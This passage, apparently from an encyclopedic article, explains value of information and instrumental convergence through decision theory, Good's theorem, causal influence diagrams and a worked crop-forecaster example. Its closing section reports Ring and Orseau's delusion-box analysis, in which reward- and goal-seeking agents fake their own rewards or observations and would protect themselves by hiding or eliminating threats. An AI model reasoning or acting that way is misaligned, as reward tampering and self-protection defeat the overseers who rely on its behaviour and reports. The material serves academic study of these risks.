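# Value of information as a driver of instrumental behaviour: why an agent would clear its view or accept a better predictive model

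## What it means for information to be worth something to an agent

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it makes an observation before it chooses. An agent is anything that selects actions for what they will lead to, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. Such an agent usually predicts better when it sees more, so it can have reason to wipe a dirty lens or order a survey even if nobody has told it to value knowledge. A change to the part of the agent that makes predictions may also improve them, and the agent would then seem to have the same reason to accept that change.

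### Beliefs, utilities and the worth of an observation

An agent that does not know the state of the world can still consider some states more likely than others. Decision theorists write these degrees of belief as probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1, which the agent updates as it gets evidence. In the standard Bayesian method, the agent starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that its observations contradict (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). If an observation fits several environments to different degrees, probability shifts toward those in which it was more likely. The agent's predictive model is whatever it uses to turn observations into probabilities of future events, such as a table of past frequencies or a neural network.

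The agent also needs a measure of what it prefers. A utility function provides this by giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook on decision making, treats a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. In its example, a traveller decides whether to carry an umbrella. The traveller gives utility 1 to sun without the umbrella, 0.9 to sun with it, −0.1 to rain with it and −1 to rain without it. After a forecast of sun, the chance of rain is 20 per cent. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.70, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.60, so the traveller carries it.

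The value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966, is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

VOI(O) = Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a)

O is the observation the agent might make, o ranges over its possible results, and P(o) is the probability of each result. EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a after the agent sees result o, and "max" selects the best action. Because the order of the operations differs between the two terms, the agent chooses the best action for each result in the first term but must choose one action for all results in the second.

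Knowing only the sunny forecast, the traveller carries the umbrella and expects 0.70. If the traveller could learn the actual weather first, they would carry the umbrella only in rain and expect 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.78, so learning the weather is worth 0.08.

With the same numbers, an informative observation can be worth nothing. After a forecast of rain, which is right 90 per cent of the time, carrying the umbrella is again the better choice, at 0 against −0.8. The forecast raises the traveller's estimate of the chance of rain from 20 to 90 per cent, but the traveller takes the umbrella either way. The forecast therefore has no value for this decision, because an observation is valuable only through the choices it could change.

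Perfect information is an observation that reveals the true state, such as the actual weather. No observation can be worth more in the same decision, so an agent should never give up more than the value of perfect information for a noisy sensor. Information is free if getting it requires the agent to give up nothing and changes only its beliefs, not its options or utilities. Free information never has negative value for an agent that updates correctly and maximises expected utility. The forecaster with a partly blocked camera illustrates this theorem.

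Economists sometimes measure the worth of information by the highest price a decision maker would pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares that price with the gain in expected utility, which is the measure defined above, and finds that the two rank sources of information alike only when the utility function is linear or exponential. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so the traveller's 0.08 is meaningful only in comparison with the traveller's other utilities.

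### The argument in five steps

An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and its utility function expresses that goal. An instrumental action is one the agent takes for what it leads to. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent that must decide whether to call the fire service and can first check for smoke. Checking lowers its utility by 20 units and brings no reward in itself, but the best policy is to check whenever a report has come in, because the agent can then use what it finds to decide whether to call.

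Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. An agent self-modifies when it acts to change its own model, decision rule, goals or computing resources. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this by giving every action two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the policy (the rule from past experience to next action) or the utility function that the agent will use from the next moment on. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code modifies itself in this sense. Ordinary learning is not self-modification, since a learner can follow one unchanging rule while its experience grows.

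With these terms the core argument runs as follows.

1. The agent ranks its actions by the results it predicts and takes the one that comes out on top. The agent offered a false view of the world tests this step, because everything there depends on whether "results" means states of the world or only what the agent observes.
2. Better predictions lead to choices that the agent expects to score higher. The forecaster with a partly blocked camera puts numbers on the gain, and the agents that turn down free information show where it fails to appear.
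3. Some of the actions open to the agent improve its predictions. Designers may try to leave such actions out, and the forecaster that may only answer questions tests how well that works.
4. The agent ranks these actions in the same way as any others, with their costs included. The assistant that can ask before it acts has to weigh a question against its price.
5. Changing its own predictive model can be one of these actions. The agent offered a better predictive model tests this extension.

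None of the steps specifies what the utility function contains, which makes it easy to generalise the argument from one agent to nearly all agents. The discussion of agents whose goals are unknown covers whether that generalisation holds, and the discussion of language-model agents covers whether existing systems behave as the argument implies.

An agent can rank information-seeking actions without wanting knowledge for its own sake. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) writes the standard calculation as a recursion, in which the value of an action is the average, over the observations that might follow it, of the value of continuing in the best way from there. Because the calculation assumes that the agent will respond well to whatever it sees, an action that yields a useful observation gets credit for the better responses it makes possible. *Instrumental convergence*, an article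 in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares this with buying a plane ticket, which people do because they want to arrive somewhere, not because they have a separate drive to buy tickets. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would value learning a fact according to the extra paperclips the fact might bring.

The credit depends on the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts the consequences of an action. An agent that counted only the immediate result would treat the smoke check as a loss of 20 and never make it.

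The last of the five steps, from a cleaner lens to a better model, is plausible, but it has the least support from the standard theory and needs its own argument. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He may act to gain information, but the information only helps him work out which game he is playing and never changes how he thinks. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence, so she can improve her own reasoning, but she then has to work out how to be sure that a change will help. Most of the mathematics describes agents like Alexei. Everitt and colleagues (2016) model an agent that can rewrite its policy or its goals, but they assume that these changes don't affect its beliefs about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes self-improvement among the actions an agent must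 be able to take, but acknowledges that its basic equations cannot adequately evaluate it.

### Three claims that often run together

Three separate claims are easy to conflate in discussions of this subject: that the information would help the agent, that the agent has an incentive to get it, and that the agent will get it. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

A variable can have positive value to an agent only if, given everything the agent already observes, it still carries information about some utility that the agent's decision can affect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and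 an estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count. Knowing the physical activity would help, and the step count helps as a proxy for it. The distance estimate adds nothing once the system has the step count, however closely it tracks activity. The paper derives these results from a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, including the agent's decision and its utility.

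The paper calls a positive value of information an "observation incentive". The term can mislead, because the system has such an incentive towards physical activity even though it cannot observe it. An incentive to *get* information also requires an available action that yields the information and loses less value than the information adds. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for control, separating whether a variable is useful to control from whether the agent can control it. In its example, a system picks posts for a user and earns reward from clicks. The user's existing opinions would be useful to control, but the choice of posts cannot change them. The opinions the user forms after reading are both useful to control and within the system's influence, so of the two, only these are subject to what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive.

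Upgrading the fitness tracker's firmware, like cleaning the dirty lens, would be useful purely for the information it brings, because it would make the step count more accurate. Forcing the count to some fixed number would gain the system nothing. The textbook's fire-alarm example gives a similar result. If the agent has to make or prevent smoke without seeing whether there is a fire, its expected utility falls from −22.6 to −23.2, because it can no longer learn anything about fire from smoke. So the agent has an incentive to prefer a sensor that tracks the world over one that shows a particular reading, at least while its utility depends on the world.

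In the 2019 diagram, though, the firmware is upstream of the system's only decision, so the system cannot affect it. To represent an agent that clears its own view, the diagram needs an earlier decision that includes this option. That decision must also account for the cost of clearing the view. In the fire-alarm problem, knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth at most 1.7 units. A tampering sensor that cost 2 units would provide useful information, but the agent would have no reason to install it. Diagrams alone are not enough to make this comparison because, as the 2021 paper acknowledges, they show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is relative to another.

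If the diagram omits an action, that is only weak evidence that the agent cannot take it. Everitt and colleagues in 2019 mention a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. An analyst who had modelled only the legal moves would have seen that the cards were worth looking at, but would have wrongly concluded that the player had no way to do so.

A real system may not act on its incentive to gain information. The 2019 paper assumes perfect rationality throughout, calling the assumption "almost always unrealistic" but defending it as a limit that behaviour may approach as intelligence increases. A less rational system can have a dirty lens, a cloth and every reason to use it, and still fail to notice the dirt or hold a false belief about what wiping does. A system may also seek information without calculating its value. Arbital points out that humans have curiosity as a separate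 drive and do not value information only as a means. A trained system might likewise repeat information-gathering behaviour because training rewarded it. Seeing a system wipe its lens is therefore not enough to tell us why it did so, and the reason matters for predicting what it will do when the lens is clean and people have deliberately blocked its view.

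## A forecaster with a partly blocked camera

In the storm example, an invented case, a program called the forecaster decides each evening whether to cover a farmer's crop. The probability of a storm on any night is 0.3. A covered crop yields 60 units whatever the weather, while an uncovered crop yields 100 units on a fine night and nothing in a storm. The forecaster's utility is the yield. Its camera points at the western sky, but a tree blocks part of the view.

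### What clearing the tree is worth

Without the camera, the forecaster expects 60 from covering the crop and 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 from leaving it open, so it leaves the crop open.

If it knew the night's weather in advance, it would cover the crop only before storms and expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Perfect information is worth 88 − 70 = 18, the most any camera could be worth.

The partly blocked camera is right 70 per cent of the time, on stormy and fine nights alike. It gives a correct storm warning with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and a false one with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It therefore warns of a storm with probability 0.42, and half of its warnings are correct. It correctly reports a fine night with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and misses a storm with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so it reports fine weather with probability 0.58.

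With the tree gone, the camera is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give probabilities of 0.27 for a correct warning, 0.07 for a false one, 0.63 for a correct fine reading and 0.03 for a missed storm.

| Camera and reading | Probability of the reading | Chance of a storm after it | Expected yield if open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, storm warning | 0.42 | 50% | 50 | Cover, for 60 |
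| Blocked, fine reading | 0.58 | 15.5% | 84.5 | Leave open |
| Clear, storm warning | 0.34 | 79.4% | 20.6 | Cover, for 60 |
| Clear, fine reading | 0.66 | 4.5% | 95.5 | Leave open |

With either camera, the forecaster does best to cover the crop after a warning and leave it open otherwise. Through the leaves it expects 0.42 × 60 + 0.49 × 100 = 74.2. The second term uses 0.49 because an open crop yields something only if the fine reading is correct. With a clear view it expects 0.34 × 60 + 0.63 × 100 = 83.4. Clearing the tree is therefore worth 83.4 − 74.2 = 9.2 for each decision. A forecaster that could remove the tree for less than 9.2 units would expect a net gain on the first night and further gains on later nights.

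If q is the camera's accuracy, covering only after a warning gives 60 × (0.7 − 0.4q) + 70q = 42 + 46q, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.46. Below about 61 per cent accuracy, this rule does worse than ignoring the camera, so the camera has no value. A forecaster whose camera was right only half the time would gain 13.4 by removing the whole tree but could gain nothing by cutting a few twigs, so it might never start if it judged each cut by its immediate effect.

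The incentive also depends on what the forecaster could do with a warning. Suppose covering the crop yields only 20. Without a camera, the forecaster still leaves the crop open and expects 70. An open crop yields an average of 50 after a warning from the blocked camera and 20.6 after a warning from the clear one. Both exceed 20, so neither camera can change the choice. The forecaster expects 70 in every case, and clearing the tree is worth nothing. Perfect information would still be worth 6, because a forecaster that knew a storm was coming would cover the crop, and a camera would have some value if its accuracy were above roughly 90.3 per cent. If covering yields 90, a forecaster with no camera or a blocked one covers every night and expects 90, while one with a clear camera expects 0.34 × 90 + 63 = 93.6. Clearing the camera is then worth 3.6, even though the blocked camera is useless.

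Clearing a view can harm others, depending on what stands in the way. Suppose the tree gives a neighbour shade worth 15 units a night. If the forecaster's utility function subtracts the neighbour's loss, clearing the tree changes its utility by 9.2 − 15 = −5.8 on the first night, before counting the labour, so it leaves the tree alone. If the function counts only the crop, clearing is worth 9.2 whether the neighbour loses 15 units or 15,000. The forecaster can therefore harm the neighbour without being hostile, because its utility function leaves the neighbour out.

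The same omission affects how the forecaster gets its view. Suppose felling the tree costs 1 unit, moving the camera to a higher pole costs 2, and both give the same clear view for one night. A forecaster that counts only the crop fells the tree to save 1 unit. If its utility function gave the neighbour's loss a tenth of its full weight, felling would cost 2.5 units and the forecaster would move the camera instead. If there were no pole, the loss would need more than half its full weight to save the tree. A little concern for others can therefore be enough to prevent harm when a harmless alternative costs little, but much more concern can be needed when there is no such alternative.

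### Why a free look never lowers the expected result

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a short proof in 1967 that free information never has negative value. He showed that choosing the best action after each possible observation gives an expected payoff at least as high as choosing the best single action without observing.

The proof takes three steps. Let a* be the action with the highest expected utility before the observation. Whatever result o the agent sees, a* is still available, so the best action after that result is at least as good:

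max EU(a | o) ≥ EU(a* | o)

Next, multiply both sides by the probability of the result and add up over all possible results:

Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o) ≥ Σ P(o) × EU(a* | o)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of looking and then doing a* regardless. That equals the expected utility of doing a* without looking, which is max EU(a). Subtracting max EU(a) from both sides leaves the value of information on the left and zero on the right.

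Good's own version, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out in full, relies on the fact that, in any table of numbers, adding up the largest entry in each column gives at least as much as the largest row total. For the clear camera, with covering back at 60, each entry below is the probability of a reading multiplied by the expected yield of an action after it.

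| | Storm warning | Fine reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Cover | 20.4 | 39.6 | 60 |
| Best in each column | 20.4 | 63 | 83.4 |

An agent that cannot look has to choose a single row, while one that can look may choose a different row for each column. Their totals are equal only if some single action is among the best after every result. When covering yields 20, leaving the crop open is such an action, because the entry for covering after a warning falls to 6.8, below the 7 for leaving the crop open.

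*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists most of the assumptions the proof relies on. The agent maximises expected utility both before and after it looks, and is certain that it will update by conditionalization, which means replacing its old probability of a storm with the probability of a storm given the reading. It will learn exactly one result from a set of mutually exclusive results that cover every possibility. The information is free, in the sense defined earlier. Looking must also have no effect on the weather. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the proof also assumes the utility of an action in a given state is the same whatever the agent has learned. The agents that turn down free information each break one of these assumptions.

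The requirement that the evidence be definite can be relaxed. A camera might show a smudge that raises the forecaster's probability of a storm without giving a definite reading. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to agents that update on such uncertain evidence using a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised.

The theorem's averages use the agent's own probabilities, so it shows that the agent should expect a gain, not that it will actually get one. Suppose the forecaster believes its camera is right 90 per cent of the time, but bad wiring makes it right only 30 per cent of the time. The forecaster expects 83.4 from following the camera but actually averages 42 + 46 × 0.3 = 55.8, less than the 70 it would get by never looking. It still has the same reason to clear the tree as it would if its belief were true.

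Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, but the forecaster has to compare a clear view with a view through leaves. If someone reversed the clear camera's reading at random on a quarter of nights, it would be right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 per cent of the time, the same as the blocked camera. The blocked camera is therefore equivalent to the clear one with noise added. By Good's theorem, a forecaster that has the noisy reading cannot expect to lose by also seeing the original, and once it has the original, the noisy reading adds no information. So the clear camera is at least as good for every possible utility function over the crop and the weather. David Blackwell, whose 1951 work Neth lists beside Good's, compared experiments in this way. The argument would fail if the tree also shielded the lens from glare, because clearing it would then make some readings better and others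 worse, and which view was better would depend on the yields.

### Who proved it, and who put a price on it

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle about evidence. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, people should act on the one based on more knowledge, and found the question "highly perplexing". The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a similar difficulty in 1957. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much else. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, it is hard to see why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has a higher expected utility. Torsell quotes Good's remark that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" at Ayer's conference had overlooked the connection.

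Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in January 1930, answered this question in a two-page proof. Brian Skyrms found it among Ramsey's papers in 1986, and a journal printed it as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Ramsey considers an agent that gives some proposition the probability p and then acts as well as it can. He shows that the agent's expected payoff, plotted against p, bends upwards. An observation splits the agent's present probability into several possible later ones, which average out to the present one. Because the curve bends upwards, the average expected payoff at the later probabilities is greater than the expected payoff at the present one, and the difference is the value of the observation.

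The forecaster's curve starts at 100 when a storm is impossible, falls in a straight line to 60 at a 40 per cent chance of a storm, and stays flat from there. At the present chance of 30 per cent, its height is 70. A clear camera changes the forecaster's estimate to either 4.5 per cent, where the height is 95.5, or 79.4 per cent, where it is 60. Weighted by their probabilities, these two heights average 83.4, which is 13.4 more than the present height.

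Ramsey's agent can adjust its actions continuously, so his curve bends everywhere and any relevant knowledge brings some gain. The forecaster has only two actions, so its curve is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. If covering yields 20, the corner moves from 40 to 80 per cent. Even a warning from the clear camera gives a probability of only 79.4 per cent, just below the corner, so both possible beliefs lie on the same straight piece and the gap is zero. An agent with many fine-grained options, such as drawing the cover part of the way, would find more observations worth having.

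The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, after a year in Cambridge, where she read another of Ramsey's papers before it was published. In one of her examples, which is much like the forecaster's problem, a photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town tomorrow for pictures that need fine weather, and weighs the gain if it is fine against the loss if it rains. Torsell explains Hosiasson's central argument with a bag of coloured coins. The average coin is fair, but red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and blue ones 30 per cent. A bettor who knows this but can't see the coin's colour has a 50 per cent chance of calling a toss correctly. A bettor who sees the colour can call heads on red and tails on blue. If two coins in five are red and the rest are blue, that bettor will be right 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 74 per cent of the time.

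Hosiasson gave two versions of the argument. In the first, she assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and concludes that the better-informed bettor will *in fact* win at least as much. In the second, she drops most of that assumption and concludes only that the better-informed bettor can *expect* to win at least as much. The forecaster with the badly wired camera expects to do at least as well by looking, but loses by it because its probabilities don't match the actual frequencies.

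L. J. Savage proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, and Good acknowledged the influence of a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer on the value of sampling. By the time Good's note appeared, Ronald Howard had applied the idea to business. The post *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells his 1966 example, in which a construction company bids for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The question is how much the company would pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid.

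Suppose the work would cost the company 100, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 110 or 150. A bid just under 110 is sure to win and earns about 10. A bid just under 150 earns about 50 but wins only half the time, for an average of 25. With the spy's report, the company can bid just under the actual rival bid and earn an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30. The report is worth the difference between 30 and 25, so the company should pay no more than 5 for it.

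The same subtraction shows that the forecaster would pay up to 9.2 units to clear the tree for one night's view, because its utility is the yield and a fixed payment lowers every outcome equally. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that when an agent's utility is not proportional to money, the difference in money between deciding with and without the information only approximates the most it would pay.

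### The case as a causal influence diagram

An analyst who wants to know whether a system has a reason to clear its view will often lack numbers like these. Influence diagrams let the analyst reason from the structure of the decision alone. Howard and James Matheson introduced them in 1981, according to *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013). In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to represent causal influence, which makes the diagram a causal influence diagram. It is a graph of nodes and arrows with no cycles, in which each node is a decision, a utility or a structure node (any other variable). No arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

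In the storm example, the diagram looks like this, with decisions and utilities in capitals:

```
  +-------------------------------+
  |                               v
CLEAR? --> view --> reading --> COVER? --> YIELD
  |                    ^                     ^
  v                    |                     |
COST                weather -----------------+
```

The forecaster first decides whether to clear the tree. Clearing it has a cost, and the decision determines how good the view is. The camera's reading depends on the view and the weather. The forecaster sees the reading, remembers whether it cleared the tree, and decides whether to cover the crop. The weather and the cover then determine the yield.

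The graphical test for value of information checks for paths through which observing a variable could give the agent information about its utility. A path can follow arrows in either direction. It is blocked if the agent knows the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or fork (A ← B → C) along it. It is also blocked where two arrows meet head to head (A → B ← C), unless the agent knows B or something that B affects. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked.

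Everitt and colleagues prove the test for a single decision and for variables that the decision does not affect. They first add an information link from the variable to the decision if there isn't one. The diagram then allows the variable to have positive value if and only if a path from the variable to a utility that the decision can influence stays open given the decision and the agent's other observations.

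If we consider only the decision about the cover and leave the camera as it is, a path runs from the reading back to the weather and on to the yield. The weather is a fork on this path. Because the forecaster does not know the weather, the path is open and the reading can be valuable. Already knowing the weather would block the path and make the reading worthless.

Knowing the state of the view can also be valuable, because the view and the weather both affect the reading, which the forecaster sees. Suppose covering the crop yields 40. After a warning from the blocked camera, the forecaster should leave the crop open, because that yields 50 on average. After a warning from the clear camera, it should cover the crop, because leaving it open yields only 20.6 on average. A forecaster that doesn't know how clear its view is can't tell whether to cover the crop after a warning. In a more extreme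 case, a fault swaps the labels "storm" and "fine" on a perfect camera half the time. The reading is then worthless on its own, and so is knowing whether the fault has occurred, but together they reveal the weather exactly and are worth the full 18.

The test establishes only that a positive value is possible. To prove that an open path is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues have to construct a case in which the observation improves the decision, not just one in which it is correlated with the utility. In the simplest case, the observed variable is a fair coin, and the agent gets 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. The agent expects 0.5 without seeing the coin and gets 1 if it sees it. Such a case exists for every diagram that passes the test, but the observation may have no value in another case with the same diagram. The storm example has the same diagram whether covering yields 60 or 20,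 yet clearing the tree is worth 9.2 in one case and nothing in the other.

### Why the forecaster needs a later decision

Suppose a different decision could change a variable X while everything the decision affects by other routes stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues say the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if that change would alter expected utility under every optimal policy. More loosely, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) says that the agent can benefit from controlling X, or would lose utility if it could no longer do so.

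A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to a utility. To apply this test to CLEAR?, the analyst has to treat COVER? as an ordinary variable by fixing the rule the forecaster will follow there, such as covering the crop after a warning. The path then runs from CLEAR? through the view, the reading and the cover to the yield, so the forecaster can have an instrumental control incentive on the view.

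The forecaster would gain even more from controlling the weather. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* repeats an older definition of the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to set a variable as well as possible. A wizard who guaranteed fine nights would raise the expected yield to 100, 16.6 more than a clear camera gives. But the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on the weather, because no arrow leads to it from either decision.

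If removing the tree cost 12, the best policy would be to leave it standing. But the incentive on the view would remain, because the thought experiment holds the cost fixed and a clear view would still raise the expected yield from 74.2 to 83.4.

A clearer view improves the harvest only through a later decision that depends on what the camera shows. If the arrow from the reading to COVER? disappeared, no path would lead from the view to the yield. The forecaster would have to choose the same action every night and could expect no more than 70, with or without the tree. The same would be true if COVER? came before the reading, because information that arrives after a choice cannot improve it. For the same reason, clearing the tree cannot improve the decision to clear it.

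Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, make this a condition for intentional control. They call an observation material to a decision if the agent can expect a higher payoff with it than without it. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to bring about an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to the outcome. At every decision along the path, the observation through which the path enters must be material. If covering yields 60, the reading is material to the COVER? decision, and the forecaster can fell the tree for the sake of the harvest. If covering yields 20, the reading is immaterial, and a forecaster that felled the tree anyway would need another reason.

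The value of clearing the tree depends heavily on the rule the analyst assumes for the later decision. When covering yields 20, the best rule is to leave the crop open whatever the camera shows, so clearing the tree is worth nothing. But if the designers have hard-wired the forecaster to cover the crop after every warning, it expects 0.42 × 20 + 49 = 57.4 through the leaves and 0.34 × 20 + 63 = 69.8 with a clear view. Clearing the tree is then worth 12.4, more than when covering yielded 60, because a clear camera raises fewer false alarms for the forecaster to obey. A system with a poor rule for using information can therefore have a stronger reason to clear its view than one with the best rule.

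### Several decisions at once

An analyst can reduce a problem with several decisions to one with a single decision by filling in the rules for the later decisions, but may not know those rules. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first complete test that does not need them. The analyst finds an information link that can carry nothing useful about any utility its decision can influence, deletes it, and searches again, since one deletion can make another link useless. The order of the deletions does not affect the result. A link from a structure node can have positive value for some choice of numbers if and only if it survives this process.

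A second decision can make an earlier observation redundant. Suppose the forecaster sees a reading at dusk, sets the cover then, and can change the setting at midnight with the same reading still available. If only the midnight setting affects the crop, seeing the reading at dusk is worth nothing, although the reading is as informative about the storm as before. To show that a surviving link can still have value, van Merwijk and colleagues build problems in which the earlier decision determines which piece of hidden information is available for the later one. The forecaster's choice about the tree is similar, since it determines how much the camera will show when the forecaster decides about the cover.

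The forecaster may also have reason to find out what is blocking its view. Suppose the tree and a scratch on the lens are equally likely to be causing the poor readings, and removing the tree costs 5 but gains nothing if the scratch is the cause. Without checking, the forecaster would expect 0.5 × 9.2 − 5 = −0.4 from removing the tree, so it would leave the tree alone. If it could check first, it would remove the tree only when that would help, and expect 0.5 × (9.2 − 5) = 2.1. Checking is therefore worth 2.1 for a single night, even though it reveals nothing about the weather. It has value because it improves the choice about the tree, which matters only because of the later choice about the cover.

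The test applies only to soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if, at each decision, the agent can work out its best rule without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This is always true for an agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions. The arrow from CLEAR? to COVER? is enough to make the storm diagram soluble, because it means the forecaster remembers whether it cleared the tree. Without that memory, it might not know how far to trust a warning. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave instrumental control incentives in diagrams with several decisions to future work. Their test therefore shows that the reading can be valuable when the forecaster decides about the cover, but to establish an incentive to clear the tree, an analyst still has to specify the rule for the later decision or do the arithmetic.

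Carey and colleagues study diagrams that are not soluble, in which the agent may forget something important. In one example, an agent sees a coin and makes a decision, then makes a second decision seeing only what it did first. It gets 1 if the second decision matches the coin. It can score 1 every time if the first decision copies the coin and the second copies the first, compared with 0.5 if it could not see its earlier action. The first decision affects the payoff only by passing information to the second. A forgetful forecaster might similarly hang a flag on the barn at dusk to record what the camera showed. Clearing an obstruction is therefore only one way an agent can act now to know more later. Carey and colleagues prove that one condition of an existing test for such diagrams is necessary, but whether the whole test is complete is still unknown.

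## An agent offered a false view of the world

So far the forecaster's utility has been the crop itself. Suppose its utility is instead the figure that the farm's scales show after the harvest, and that it can get a device that makes its sensors display anything. It could set the scales to read 100 after every night, instead of the 83.4 it expects with a clear camera and accurate scales. A forecaster whose utility is the crop gains nothing from a false 100. If the device also replaced the camera's picture, that forecaster would lose the 13.4 units a night that a clear camera is worth to it. Whether an agent has reason to see the world accurately therefore depends on whether its utility function is defined over the state of the world or only over its sensor readings.

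### The delusion box and four agents

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) analyses a device of this kind, called a delusion box. The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but an agent this capable will not miss an opportunity through lack of intelligence.

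At each step the agent's action has two parts. One acts on the environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the observation before the agent receives it. At the start this program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, and then ask which agents would use it.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it keep using the box? | What it sees if it does |
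|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with each observation | Yes | The world, with a false reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | Its own invention |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Yes | Its own predictions |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can manage | No | – |

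Suppose a reward-seeking agent gives probability P to the box's existence, expects an average reward of r without using it, and can receive a reward of at most 1. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes perfect rewards in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.834, the forecaster's clear-camera yield on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent will use the box by the time it is 86 per cent sure the box exists. The threshold is below certainty for any r below 1, so enough exploration will take the agent past it.

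The goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing. Its utility halves with every step of delay, and it judges success only by its observations. If it could use the box to fake the right observations in 3 steps, and would need 10 steps to achieve the goal without it, it would use the box whenever the probability of the faking succeeding was above 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent's only goal is to predict well. It programs the box to produce a sequence it can easily foresee and shuts out the world, because surprises from the world could only lower its utility. Ring and Orseau argue that it does this early, because it makes fewer mistakes in learning that the box exists than it would in learning everything else about the environment. An agent that seeks accurate predictions has reason to look at the world only if it needs those predictions for something outside the box.

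The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility when it sees something it thought improbable, because such an observation eliminates many candidate environments. It already knows anything it could write into the box, so it would learn nothing from seeing it there. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment."

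Hibbard remarks that these arguments are not complete proofs, though Ring and Orseau write them formally. Ring and Orseau themselves label most of their results "statements" and "arguments". The argument for the reward-seeking agent needs little beyond the inequality. The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker because they make it only for an agent that already knows its true environment, and they merely expect a learning agent to behave the same way. Even then, they claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, which leaves room for occasional use.

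Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that has given itself a perfect reward still has something to protect if the environment can read and rewrite its code, because the false reward lasts only as long as the code does. In a simplified case where the delusion box alters only the reward, they argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It would therefore still have reason to keep a clear view of anything that might threaten it. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which it could secure "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for danger means letting in observations it may fail to predict.

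### Utility computed from a learned model

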